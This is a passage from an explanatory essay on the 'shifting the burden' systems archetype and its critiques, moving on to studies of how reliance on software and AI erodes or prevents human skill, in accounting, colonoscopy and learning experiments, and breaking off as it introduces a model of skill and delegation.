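Both sides enter the arrangement willingly because each sees the benefit at once and the cost much later. According to Meadows, the intervenor may not foresee that a little help can lead to growing dependence, which eventually strains the intervenor's own resources. Those who receive the help may not think through their long-term loss of control or how vulnerable they will be if the help stops. The intervenor may come to believe that the help was needed all along. *The Systems Thinker* compares this pattern to the childhood of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her parents did everything for her, and each time they did, they became surer that she was helpless. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan,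 refused to accept this and pushed her to become self-reliant.

Some remedies also hide the state of the system from the people in it. Meadows describes a boy in a country at war who takes a drug to feel tireless and brave. The drug doesn't improve his situation and probably makes it worse, but it changes how he perceives it. Similarly, a subsidy can keep a badly run company's accounts showing a profit. This is a strong form of loss of pressure, because people who can't see a problem have no reason to act on it, however serious it becomes.

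A remedy has to be repeated if its effect is temporary. Intoxication wears off, a company spends its subsidy, and rain washes fertiliser out of the soil. The same amount would be enough each time, however, and the dose rises only if the system's own contribution shrinks, leaving the intervenor a larger gap to fill.

Let I be the amount of work that the intervenor does, which is also the amount that the system can no longer do for itself. Suppose that each unit of help wears away g units of the system's own ability per period, and that the system wins back a share h of the ability it has lost. Then:

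dI/dt = (g − h) × I

If g is larger than h, the help grows exponentially until the intervenor is doing everything. Suppose the branch has 100 claims a month and head office takes on 5 of them, with g at 12 per cent a month and h at 2 per cent (invented figures). Head office will be handling 10 after seven months, 20 after fourteen, and all 100 after two and a half years, even though the claims have become no harder. If h is larger than g, the people at the branch learn faster than they lose skill, so the branch recovers and the experts leave.

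The 1995 model doesn't produce this escalation. In the run with the symptomatic solution, the share of the symptom that this solution removes each period falls from 27 per cent to 10 and stays there. Escalation requires a system that used to cope, but the fundamental solution in this model starts at zero, so the symptomatic solution doesn't replace an existing ability, and people instead fail to build one.

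Some of Meadows's examples mix several mechanisms. She observed that once pensions, retirement communities and nursing homes existed, most families no longer had the space, time, skills or willingness to care for their old people. The loss of space, time and skills is lost capacity, while the loss of willingness is closer to lost pressure. Her pesticide example also involves a fix that fails. Pesticides spare farmers from asking why the pests came. They also allow more single-crop farming and more destruction of the ecosystems that kept insects in check, which later brings larger outbreaks.

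As Meadows said, shifting a burden is often a good idea. Vaccines and calculators create dependence that most people are content to live with. The refrigerator manufacturer could reasonably outsource its payroll permanently, because it never meant to excel at payroll. It could not reasonably do the same with refrigeration design if it still wants to design its own refrigerators. Help also becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. A branch that has handed off 5 claims in 100 can take them back with some effort, but a branch that has handed off all of them may have nobody left who knows how to handle one.

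## How to test whether a case has one of these structures

Suppose the insurance branch sends more claims to head office every year. Its adjusters may be losing their skill, as the archetype predicts. But storms may have become more common in the area, or customers may have started buying more complicated policies. Someone who believes in the archetype could draw the same causal loop diagram in each case, so the diagram can't show which explanation is true.

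### What the arrows leave open

The system dynamicist George Richardson has criticised causal loop diagrams since the 1970s. Citing his 1986 paper, Dowling and colleagues argue that the signs of a system's loops are not enough to predict its behaviour, because the behaviour comes from the stocks and flows.

An "s" or "o" arrow can also mislead when it points to a stock. The household's debt, for example, kept rising even when the fee fell. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson finds the same flaw in a diagram of an epidemic and adds that every complete loop contains a stock, so at least one arrow in every loop has this flaw.

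He would keep the diagrams but use plus and minus signs, which can also mean "adds to" and "subtracts from", and draw boxes around the obvious stocks. These changes fix the notation, but the signs still don't show how strong the loops are, so a diagnosis needs some measurements.

A modeller who has the signs right still has choices to make, such as whether to treat the fix as a flow or a stock. In the two models of fixes that fail by Dowling and colleagues, the problem followed much the same course either way. The failure therefore doesn't depend on that choice, but a graph of the problem won't show which model is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the fix. Water dropped on a wildfire is a flow, which ends when the flights stop, whereas fire stations are a stock and would remain for years after a government stopped building them.

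### How deep a fundamental solution has to go

Every cause has a further cause, so it is unclear what makes a solution "fundamental". Daniel Kim raised this difficulty in The Systems Thinker. In the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers that had relied on inspecting finished goods for defects began to improve their production processes instead. This was the fundamental solution compared with inspection. Once production had improved, companies could see shortcomings in how they developed products, and further work on production became the symptomatic solution.

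Kim's other example is a team whose members quarrel. Building loyalty to the team deals with the quarrels better than pretending all is well, but a close-knit team may start to fight with the rest of the company. If its members respond by drawing closer, they make that conflict worse, so the fundamental solution to the quarrels has become a fix that fails for the conflict with the company.

Kim replies that the archetype is valuable more for what people learn as they dig deeper than for any final answer. That may be enough for a workshop, but it doesn't help anyone find out that a diagnosis is wrong. "Fundamental" is more useful as a comparison between two remedies for one named symptom. However many deeper causes there are, better production is more fundamental than inspection because fewer defective goods leave the line even when nobody inspects them.

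### Explaining any disappointment afterwards

The most serious objection is that people can describe almost any disappointing policy as an archetype once they know how it turned out. Wolstenholme (2004) unintentionally gives an example in *Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling*, when he tries to explain why organisations so rarely adopt the long-term solutions that systems thinkers recommend. He wrote that one could call this "limits to success", because quicker remedies hold the long-term ones back, or "shifting the burden", because managers prefer quick fixes, and he accepted either description. But the two archetypes have different loops, so facts that fit both are weak evidence for each.

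Lane and Smart objected that the method asks people to see the world through the archetypes, which leaves them unable to question whether the archetypes are appropriate. They quoted Senge's comparison of archetypes to stock characters such as the eccentric inventor. Senge admitted that we often respond to such types more than to the person in front of us, but he hoped that archetypes, like stock characters, might open up new perceptions. Even for people who accept the method, matching archetypes to real problems is not straightforward, as Sánchez (2024) notes in the systematic review *Exploring the landscape of system dynamics archetypes*.

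Wolstenholme warns against treating every pair of loops as an archetype, and counts a pair only if a deliberately chosen policy drives it. This criterion excludes many natural processes, but it can't exclude a disappointing policy, because that also begins with a deliberate choice.

In 1980, Forrester and Senge proposed a stricter check for general models. The modeller keeps the general model's structure, puts in the numbers from one case, and sees whether the result passes the usual tests of a model. Fourteen years later, Lane and Smart knew of no published example.

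### Wolstenholme's four archetypes

Wolstenholme (2003), in *Towards the definition and use of a core set of archetypal structures*, reduced the growing list of archetypes to four. Each pairs an intended loop, through which somebody tries to get a result, with an unintended loop that the action sets off, often in another part of the organisation.

| Intended loop | Unintended loop | Wolstenholme's name | Older archetypes it includes |
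|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Reinforcing | Out of control | Fixes that fail, shifting the burden, accidental adversaries |
| Reinforcing | Balancing | Underachievement | Limits to success, tragedy of the commons, growth and underinvestment |
| Reinforcing | Reinforcing | Relative achievement | Success to the successful |
| Balancing | Balancing | Relative control | Escalation, drifting goals |

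Wolstenholme's example of "out of control" is a full hospital that sends patients home early. This frees beds, as intended, but some patients leave before they are ready, and when they return they fill beds again, which leads to more early discharges. He thinks boundaries between organisations hide such effects, because the hospital's managers control when patients leave but not the care they get afterwards. He pairs each problem with a solution that weakens the unintended loop while the original policy continues. Here the hospital would choose more carefully whom to discharge early and arrange support for them at home, but that support has to come from services already short of capacity.

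The scheme puts fixes that fail and shifting the burden in the same row, although they may call for different responses. It also fits loss of capacity better than loss of pressure. The refrigerator manufacturer, for example, stopped recruiting because its contractor had done the job well. That case had two balancing loops, and both reduced the shortage of engineers, so it doesn't belong under "relative control" either, where the second loop works against the first.

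### Searching a finished model

A computer can search for Wolstenholme's archetypes because he defined them as exact combinations of loops. *Towards the algorithmic detection of archetypal structures in system dynamics* (Schoenenberger, Schmid and Schwaninger, 2015) proposed two algorithms that cover all four archetypes. The method treats a model as a network of variables joined by arrows and scores each "s" arrow +1 and each "o" arrow −1. Multiplying the scores around a loop gives +1 for a reinforcing loop and −1 for a balancing one. The user picks the variable they care about, and the program lists the pairs of loops through it that match one of the archetypes.

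*Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (Schoenenberger, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) tried this on two well-known models. The smaller one, with 22 variables and 6 loops, describes how phosphorus from farmland can suddenly turn a clear lake into one choked with algae. Earlier work explained the change by two loops. When the water holds more phosphorus, more of it flows out of the lake, which is a balancing loop. But the sediment on the lake bed also releases more phosphorus, which is a reinforcing loop that dominates past a certain point.

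The search missed that pair. It found two cases of "underachievement", but those would describe somebody trying to increase the phosphorus. Schoenenberger and colleagues explain that Wolstenholme's definition of "out of control" requires the two loops to share more than the variable of interest, and they suggest relaxing this requirement. But the strict definition seems right here. When a fix fails, the remedy itself drives the reinforcing loop, as borrowing drives the household's debt. The water flowing out of the lake is not a remedy, and it doesn't cause the sediment to release phosphorus.

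The search had the opposite problem in the larger model, World2, Forrester's 1971 model of world population, industry, resources and pollution. World2 has 64 variables and 80 loops, and the search found 99 cases of "underachievement" around population alone. When Schoenenberger and colleagues limited the search to a set of 24 short loops, 20 cases remained. These came from only four reinforcing and seven balancing loops, because each loop can pair with several others. Finding an archetype in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the archetype explains anything. Schoenenberger and colleagues say that larger models are more likely to contain such structures and that not all of those found are plausible explanations.

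Some of the 20 were still useful. In four of them, capital investment raises food production, which increases population until other loops reduce it. Schoenenberger and colleagues added three links through which investment also reduced deaths, pollution and the use of natural resources. The model's population then grew almost in a straight line until the end of the simulation, instead of overshooting and collapsing. The search had helped identify changes that affect the model's behavior, but a program that uses only the arrows between variables can't determine whether real investment would have those three effects.

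### Five tests for a diagnosis

The five tests below use measurements of the case itself to check for shifting the burden. A diagnosis should pass all five, because a harmless remedy could pass any single test. The tests work best if people write down the symptom, the remedy and the supposed fundamental solution before looking at the results.

In shifting the burden, the symptom should return when people stop using the remedy. Its return alone proves little, since a house also gets cold when the heating is turned off in winter. A more useful test is whether the symptom is worse than it was before anyone used the remedy, under similar conditions. If it is, the system has probably lost some of its own ability to cope. Meadows warned that people who withdraw from a remedy usually find that things have deteriorated a good deal. In a fix that fails, the symptom comes back while people are still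 applying the remedy. In the simple equations for that archetype, the problem gets worse after people stop only until the side effect of past use has faded.

The dose needed to keep the symptom at a given level should rise relative to the workload. When the branch's claims double from 100 to 200 a month, head office can go from handling 5 claims to 10 without the dose rising, but handling 20 would be a higher dose. A dose can also rise for other reasons. Doctors may need a stronger malaria drug because the parasite has become resistant, even if their patients' own immunity is unchanged. The dose stops rising once the system has no ability left to lose, so measurements that begin late can miss the increase. A system that never learned to cope may need only a constant dose, as in the 1995 simulation. Such a system fails this test, and the strongest objection to the remedy is then that it keeps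 an ability from forming.

The capacity for the fundamental solution should fall as people use the remedy more, and it has to be measured without the remedy. The insurer could give adjusters at several branches the same difficult claim to settle without calling head office, and repeat the exercise each year. One round would not be enough, because branches with weak staff probably call more often in the first place. If skill falls faster at the branches that call most, even among those that started out equally skilled, the remedy is a likely cause. When the suspected harm is loss of pressure, the test should measure effort, such as the number of engineers a company is trying to recruit. For a fix that fails, the test should measure the side effect and whether each unit of the problem removed eventually brings back more than one.

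A fundamental solution should exist and work, which critics of a quick remedy often take for granted. The best evidence is a similar place that adopted the slower solution and no longer has the symptom. The time the solution takes also matters. Wolstenholme's long-term answer to crowded hospitals is to expand hospitals and the services that care for patients afterwards together. He estimates that such thinking takes about 15 years to develop and implement in the UK, so it is reasonable for a hospital manager who needs beds this winter to look for something else as well.

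Finally, rival explanations should fail. One is that an outside cause has grown worse. If storms explain the branch's difficulties, nearby branches that rarely call head office should be struggling too. Another is that the system has lost an ability it no longer needs. Whether it still needs the ability depends on how likely the remedy is to fail and how much harm would follow. Let b be the yearly benefit of relying on the remedy, q the chance that it fails in a given year, and L the extra loss from a failure because the old ability has gone. Dependence is worthwhile on average if b is greater than q × L. In an invented example, relying on head office's experts saves the insurer $200,000 a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that they will be unavailable. If the branch would then lose an extra $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, which is less than the saving. If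 it would lose an extra $10 million, the expected cost rises to $500,000 a year and exceeds the saving. L tends to grow as the branch hands over more of its work, so dependence that was worthwhile at first can later cost more than it saves.

### Smallpox vaccines and calculators

Meadows listed vaccination and calculators among her examples of burden-shifting. People used to build up partial immunity to smallpox, and children used to do arithmetic in their heads or on paper. She thought that full protection from a vaccine, if it lasted, was surely better than partial natural immunity. The five tests support her view on smallpox more strongly than she stated it.

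| Test | Smallpox vaccination | Calculators |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom returns when the remedy stops | Yes before eradication, no since | Yes, for sums people can't do unaided |
| The dose rises | No, it fell to almost nothing | Possibly, if people use them for ever easier sums |
| Capacity falls with use | Yes, few people now have natural immunity | Plausible, but Meadows gave no measurements |
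| A fundamental solution exists and works | Not in natural immunity | Yes, practice |
| Rival explanations fail | No, the lost immunity is of little use | Only for some skills |

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. Countries ended routine vaccination, and the disease did not come back. The first test would have given the opposite answer in 1950, because the virus was still circulating and would have spread again. Stopping a remedy before it has removed the cause can make it look merely symptomatic. Natural immunity was a poor candidate for the fundamental solution. People acquired it by catching smallpox, which killed about three in ten of those infected, so preserving natural immunity would have meant keeping the disease. Vaccination was the fundamental solution because it removed the cause. Some dependence on vaccine remains, because there is a small risk that the virus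 could escape from a laboratory and cause very large losses in a population with little immunity. This is a good reason to keep vaccine in storage.

Calculators come closer to the archetype. Children learn arithmetic through practice, and they plausibly practise less when a machine gives the answer. To find out whether their skill falls as a result, researchers would have to test pupils without calculators and compare heavy users with light users. Even if skill has fallen, losing long division hardly matters to most adults, since calculators are cheap and rarely fail. Losing the ability to estimate matters more, because someone who types 4,800 instead of 480 gets a correct answer to the wrong sum, and needs enough arithmetic to notice that it is ten times too big.

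## How reliance on automation and AI erodes skill

Most people never find out how much arithmetic skill they have lost by using calculators, because they never have to give them up. Accountants at a firm in northern Europe struggled to do their work after the firm took away a program they had relied on for seven years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses "shifting the burden" to explain what happened. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. The firm has almost 1,000 employees and is given a pseudonym in the study.

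### Seven years with the software

The work was fixed asset accounting, which means recording how a company's buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. In an invented example, a company buys a van for €30,000 and writes off €6,000 a year in its own accounts, while the tax rules let it write off €7,500 in the first year. The accountant has to keep both schedules and record the €1,500 difference. Such differences accumulate, and if nobody adjusts for them, the books eventually stop matching. By then it is hard to find the source of the mismatch.

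The firm's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The vendor updated the program when the law changed. The firm took some precautions. The program could display the logic behind its figures, and the firm chose one accountant to attend outside training and pass the knowledge on to the others.

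With the program, errors that had been frequent became rare, so the tax office asked fewer questions. The accountants seldom opened the explanations because they saw little practical use in them. One recalled that she often stopped listening during internal training because the software already handled whatever the trainer was describing. When the tax office did ask a question, another accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but sent them off without examining them.

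Their managers relaxed as well. The firm encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside training but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The team leader later said that while the software was in use, the possibility of losing skills had not occurred to them.

In 2015 senior managers decided to run the firm's accounting on a single system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for their training disliked the decision and left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The old program had always recorded the differences between the two depreciation schedules. Nobody had done so since the switch, and one accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's vendor to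 trace the differences and correct the reports.

The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They worked out how the program had made its calculations by studying its spreadsheets and old client files, which they could still open. They also read the regulations and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret them. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm has since tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but it now expects each team to understand the work.

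### The loops behind the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat the burden of the work as the problem symptom. Two balancing loops could reduce it. In one, a heavy task makes accountants pay close attention, attention builds skill, and skill makes the task lighter. This is the fundamental solution, and the firm depended on it before 2008. In the other, a heavy task leads accountants to rely on software, which lightens the task at once. From 2008 the firm relied almost entirely on this symptomatic solution.

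The accountants' growing trust in the program is part of a reinforcing loop. More reliance makes people more complacent (s), and complacency reduces their attention to the task (o). Attention maintains skill (s), skill reduces the task's difficulty (o), and greater difficulty increases reliance (s). The two "o" arrows cancel out, so each pass around the loop reduces skill further.

Another reinforcing loop runs through management. Reliance on the software improved the firm's results (s), good results made managers complacent (s), and complacent managers did less to enforce training (o). With less enforcement, the accountants paid less attention (s), and from there the loop continues as before. This loop helps explain why nobody stepped in. A manager who checked the results would have seen accurate reports finished in less time, with no sign that anything was wrong.

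Both loops began when pressure fell, because the task was going well and the accountants and their managers had no reason to worry about it. Capacity declined later. When the firm withdrew the program in 2015, it cut the loop that relied on software, and the loop that relied on attention became dominant again. The work became a burden again, which made people learn.

The arrow from falling skill to a greater need for software was weaker than the diagram suggests. As long as the program ran, it did the work, so the accountants' falling skill didn't make their work any heavier. For seven years their skill could decline without creating a need for more software, and they felt the loss only in 2015. The insurance branch, by contrast, called head office more often as its own staff became less skilled. Watching for a rising dose of the fix, one of the signs of shifting the burden, would therefore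 not have alerted anyone at the accounting firm.

It is also debatable whether skill was the fundamental solution. Much of the burden came from complicated tax law and from clients with many assets, which skill cannot change. If the only aim is to lighten the work, good software is arguably the more fundamental remedy, and the firm could have handed over its asset accounting as sensibly as the refrigerator manufacturer outsourced its payroll. The diagnosis depends on the accountants needing to understand the figures, which they did in this case. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, points out that misconduct in tax reporting can bring penalties for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

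### How far to trust the case

Nobody measured the accountants' skills in 2008, 2015 or 2017. The interviews began in November 2016, after the program was no longer in use, and only four of the interviewees had lost skill themselves. All the evidence about the years of growing trust comes from people's memories. The length of that period is also uncertain, since the 2018 paper says the firm used the program for over a decade and the 2023 paper says seven years.

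The errors of 2015 are weaker evidence of lost skill than they seem. Reports had contained frequent errors before 2008 too, so some would probably have returned even if the accountants had kept all their skill. The accountants were also learning a new system and had just lost their best-trained colleague. The kind of error does point to lost knowledge, because leaving out a step you don't know exists is a different problem from getting a calculation wrong.

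Two of the accountants joined the department at about the time the program arrived, and they had handled ordinary cases but never learned the finer points. The software probably kept them from developing a skill, while a more experienced colleague lost one she already had.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were studying automation in general when they came across the loss of skill. During the analysis, they adopted "shifting the burden" because it seemed to fit what they were hearing, then built their diagram by following Senge's guidelines. They also went back to the interviews to look for evidence against their ideas and asked practising accountants to assess the finished model. The accountants found it understandable and relevant to their work, which is encouraging but doesn't show that each causal link in the diagram operated in the firm. Lane and Smart's objection applies here, since researchers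 who look at a case through an archetype will tend to find its loops.

The program also followed fixed rules and hardly ever made a mistake. A chatbot that makes more mistakes might keep its users more alert, but it can also take over far more of a person's work than a program that only handles depreciation. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measurements of people using AI, because one firm's experience with older software can't settle it.

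### Three reasons for a low score

Unassisted performance, or how well people do a task without the AI, can be poor for different reasons. Suppose an adjuster at the insurance branch could once settle eight out of ten difficult claims by herself, but after two years of sending them to head office, she can settle only five. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for cases like hers, in which people lose a skill through disuse.

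A colleague who joined after the branch started calling head office might also settle five, because he never learned to do better. A third adjuster might settle five because she is used to getting help and gives up early, although she could settle eight if she kept trying.

| Outcome | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | The person can no longer do what they once could | The same people do worse without the tool than before they had it, while trying equally hard |
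| Skill never formed | The person learned less than they otherwise would have | Beginners who learn with the tool do worse without it than beginners who never had it |
| Less effort on the day | The person could do better but doesn't try as hard | The score recovers when people have a good reason to try |

Employers who mistake low effort for lost skill may pay for unnecessary retraining. They may also assume that workers have lost a skill they never learned, and expect a short refresher course to restore it.

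*AI as Teammate* calls lost skill the most visible of these failures, because people do badly on assessments they used to pass. But the loss is visible only if somebody keeps assessing them. The accounting firm didn't, and the loss stayed hidden until the software was gone.

### Looking for polyps without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes people to lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

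*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures afterwards. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

Other researchers have disputed the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their objection that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The critics also noted that Budzyń and colleagues had not reported how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

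The withdrawal times help determine which of the three outcomes this was. If doctors who are used to the AI search faster when it is switched off, they will miss more adenomas even if their skill is unchanged. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the more general point that before-and-after comparisons can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of cases or long-term trends. The paper proposes introducing a tool to one team after another in random order and testing people without it along the way. Teams still waiting for the tool would then show what would have happened without it. The tests would also need to give people a reason to try hard.

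A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

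| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise in less experienced doctors' detection rate while they had the AI was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after the AI was removed than at the start, but that difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later procedures. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed the same, about what chance would produce.

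Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using the AI in some procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The harm may therefore be temporary. If so, it would look more like a change of habit than a loss of skill, although the Norwegian doctors could also have lost a little skill and rebuilt it in the procedures that followed.

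Another explanation is that the AI may have helped too little for the doctors to rely on it. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they never came to rely on it, removing it would not make their performance worse.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. The less experienced doctors gained almost a year and a half of practice between the first and last stages, which could have hidden some harm. Pedersen and colleagues find the same weakness in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady. So the claim that AI has already made doctors less skilled rests on one disputed study, but the evidence against it is too weak to dismiss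 the concern.

### Learners who let the AI do the work

The evidence on skills that never form is much better, because researchers can assign beginners at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, teachers went over an earlier lesson, and then each classroom was randomly assigned to practise the maths with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor built on the same AI, or neither.

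The ordinary chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, would give pupils the answer, while the tutor offered hints. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When everyone then worked without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

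The chatbot group learned less from practice than the pupils who practised unaided. Because the comparison is with other pupils, it can't show whether anyone forgot maths they used to know. Practice scores also seem to be a poor measure of learning, since the tutor group scored far higher during practice but did no better afterwards.

The experiment doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because the tutor also made fewer mistakes than the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues had given it the correct solutions, so the benefit of hints can't be separated from the benefit of accuracy. The researchers also assigned whole classrooms rather than individual pupils, so the experiment had far fewer independent cases than pupils.

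*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among programmers. Fifty-two people who regularly used Python were given two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

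The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin report a 17 per cent gap, though 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27.) The AI group gained little in return. Their average time was slightly shorter, but the difference could easily have been chance. They did all finish the second task, while four people in the other group did not.

Shen and Tamkin measured a skill that didn't form. They describe the result at one point as an "erosion" of understanding, but none of the participants had used Trio before, so they had no understanding of it to lose. This can happen to experienced people as well as novices, and more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years.

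The probable reason is that participants with the AI ran into fewer errors, typically one, compared with three for those without it. Participants without the AI had to find the causes themselves, and many of their errors had to do with how Trio works. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about debugging, which means finding and fixing faults in code.

The effect also seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups. The four who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to work, those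 who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

The experiment's conditions probably encouraged people to learn little. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and nobody needed Trio for their job. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Coding agents now do much more of the work themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expect people who use them to learn even less. In an early pilot, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

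Both experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials, describes one in which Barcaui waited 45 days before giving 120 people a surprise test. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A gap that remains after six weeks is unlikely to come from people being tired or lazy on one day.

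### Giving up sooner

In other experiments, low effort is the likelier explanation. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 participants for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the tasks as mathematics and reading. After brief help from AI, people gave up more readily and did worse on their own than people who had received no help. According to Fan, the gap in performance was about 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate difference, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

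Brief help from AI is very unlikely to have destroyed anyone's ability to read or do arithmetic. The drop in persistence suggests that people who had just seen problems solved for them were less willing to struggle with the next one. Some of the gap may also come from practice, because the people without AI had been solving problems on their own. An experiment that paid people for correct answers could help separate these two explanations. If payment closed the gap, that would mean the people who had used AI had been trying less hard.

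In the archetype's terms, people who give up sooner have suffered a loss of pressure, while people who never learned the skill lack capacity.

### When people learn more with AI

Several trials found that using AI made people more capable. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with access to AI and some without. A supervisor watched the sessions to prevent cheating. Fan reports that those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and that most of the advantage remained a week later. Students who used the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

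Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit by reversing the usual roles. Their 968 participants practised responding to other people with empathy, and the AI only assessed and guided them. The participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The AI could not do the task for them, so they did all the practice themselves.

Fan concludes that the effect of AI on unassisted performance ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that it seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. This interpretation fits the trials well, but nobody has yet tested it directly. Researchers can randomly assign the kind of AI people get but not how they use it, and stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations.

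*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides partial evidence on whether AI help causes people to learn less. The experiment varied how easy it was to get help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when it was easier. Those who never asked improved substantially between the first and last unassisted rounds, and how people used the AI in between was associated with how much they improved. But people who find the puzzles hard will probably both ask for more help and improve less, which could explain some of the association.

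It is unclear whether AI that withholds answers can improve people's skills or only prevent their loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tested ways to get people to hand over less of their thinking, reports that restricting answers has prevented losses in earlier studies but has not yet made people better than they would have been without AI. The tutor in the Turkish school fits that pattern. Contractor and Reyes did find such a gain, but their students used ordinary AI that would write the whole essay on request. Most of the students didn't ask it to, which may be due more to the students than to the tool's design.

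### From experiments to ordinary use

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months, while the accountants used their software for years. Data on ordinary use cover longer periods but are weaker evidence about causes. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a platform for learning mathematics. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could easily solve. Fan reports that their scores later fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This suggests that students were practising less and getting AI to answer for them when they could, though they also changed in many other ways over those years, including through the pandemic.

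*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted practice among competitive programmers. It found a pattern that fits such practice and that the programmers' existing skill alone does not explain. The paper does not claim that AI caused the differences between groups of programmers.

Fan argues that no existing study justifies a claim about whole populations, in either direction. Companies that run AI services can see millions of conversations but not what their users can do alone, while trials that test people alone rarely include more than about a thousand. This seems right, especially for the loss of skills people already have. But at least several randomised trials have examined skills that never form, and they consistently show that people who let the AI do the work tend to learn less.

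People also misjudge how automation and AI affect their skills. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game with an AI's help and then without it. Without the help, they showed no reliable advantage over people who had never had it, yet they rated their success higher. Those who had scored best with the AI tended to score worst without it. Only participants who often explained their thinking to the AI as they played did better than the group that never had help. The accountants had been just as confident. One of the most experienced told the interviewers that because the program worked, relying on it had carried no danger.

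## When lost skill can be rebuilt and when it cannot

The accountants rebuilt much of their skill within about two years of losing their software. Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that a whole society might not recover its skill so quickly. They conclude from a mathematical model that a society that delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it.

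### Two equations for skill and delegation

Let H be human capability, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and D the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. If everyone delegates the same share, the model is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

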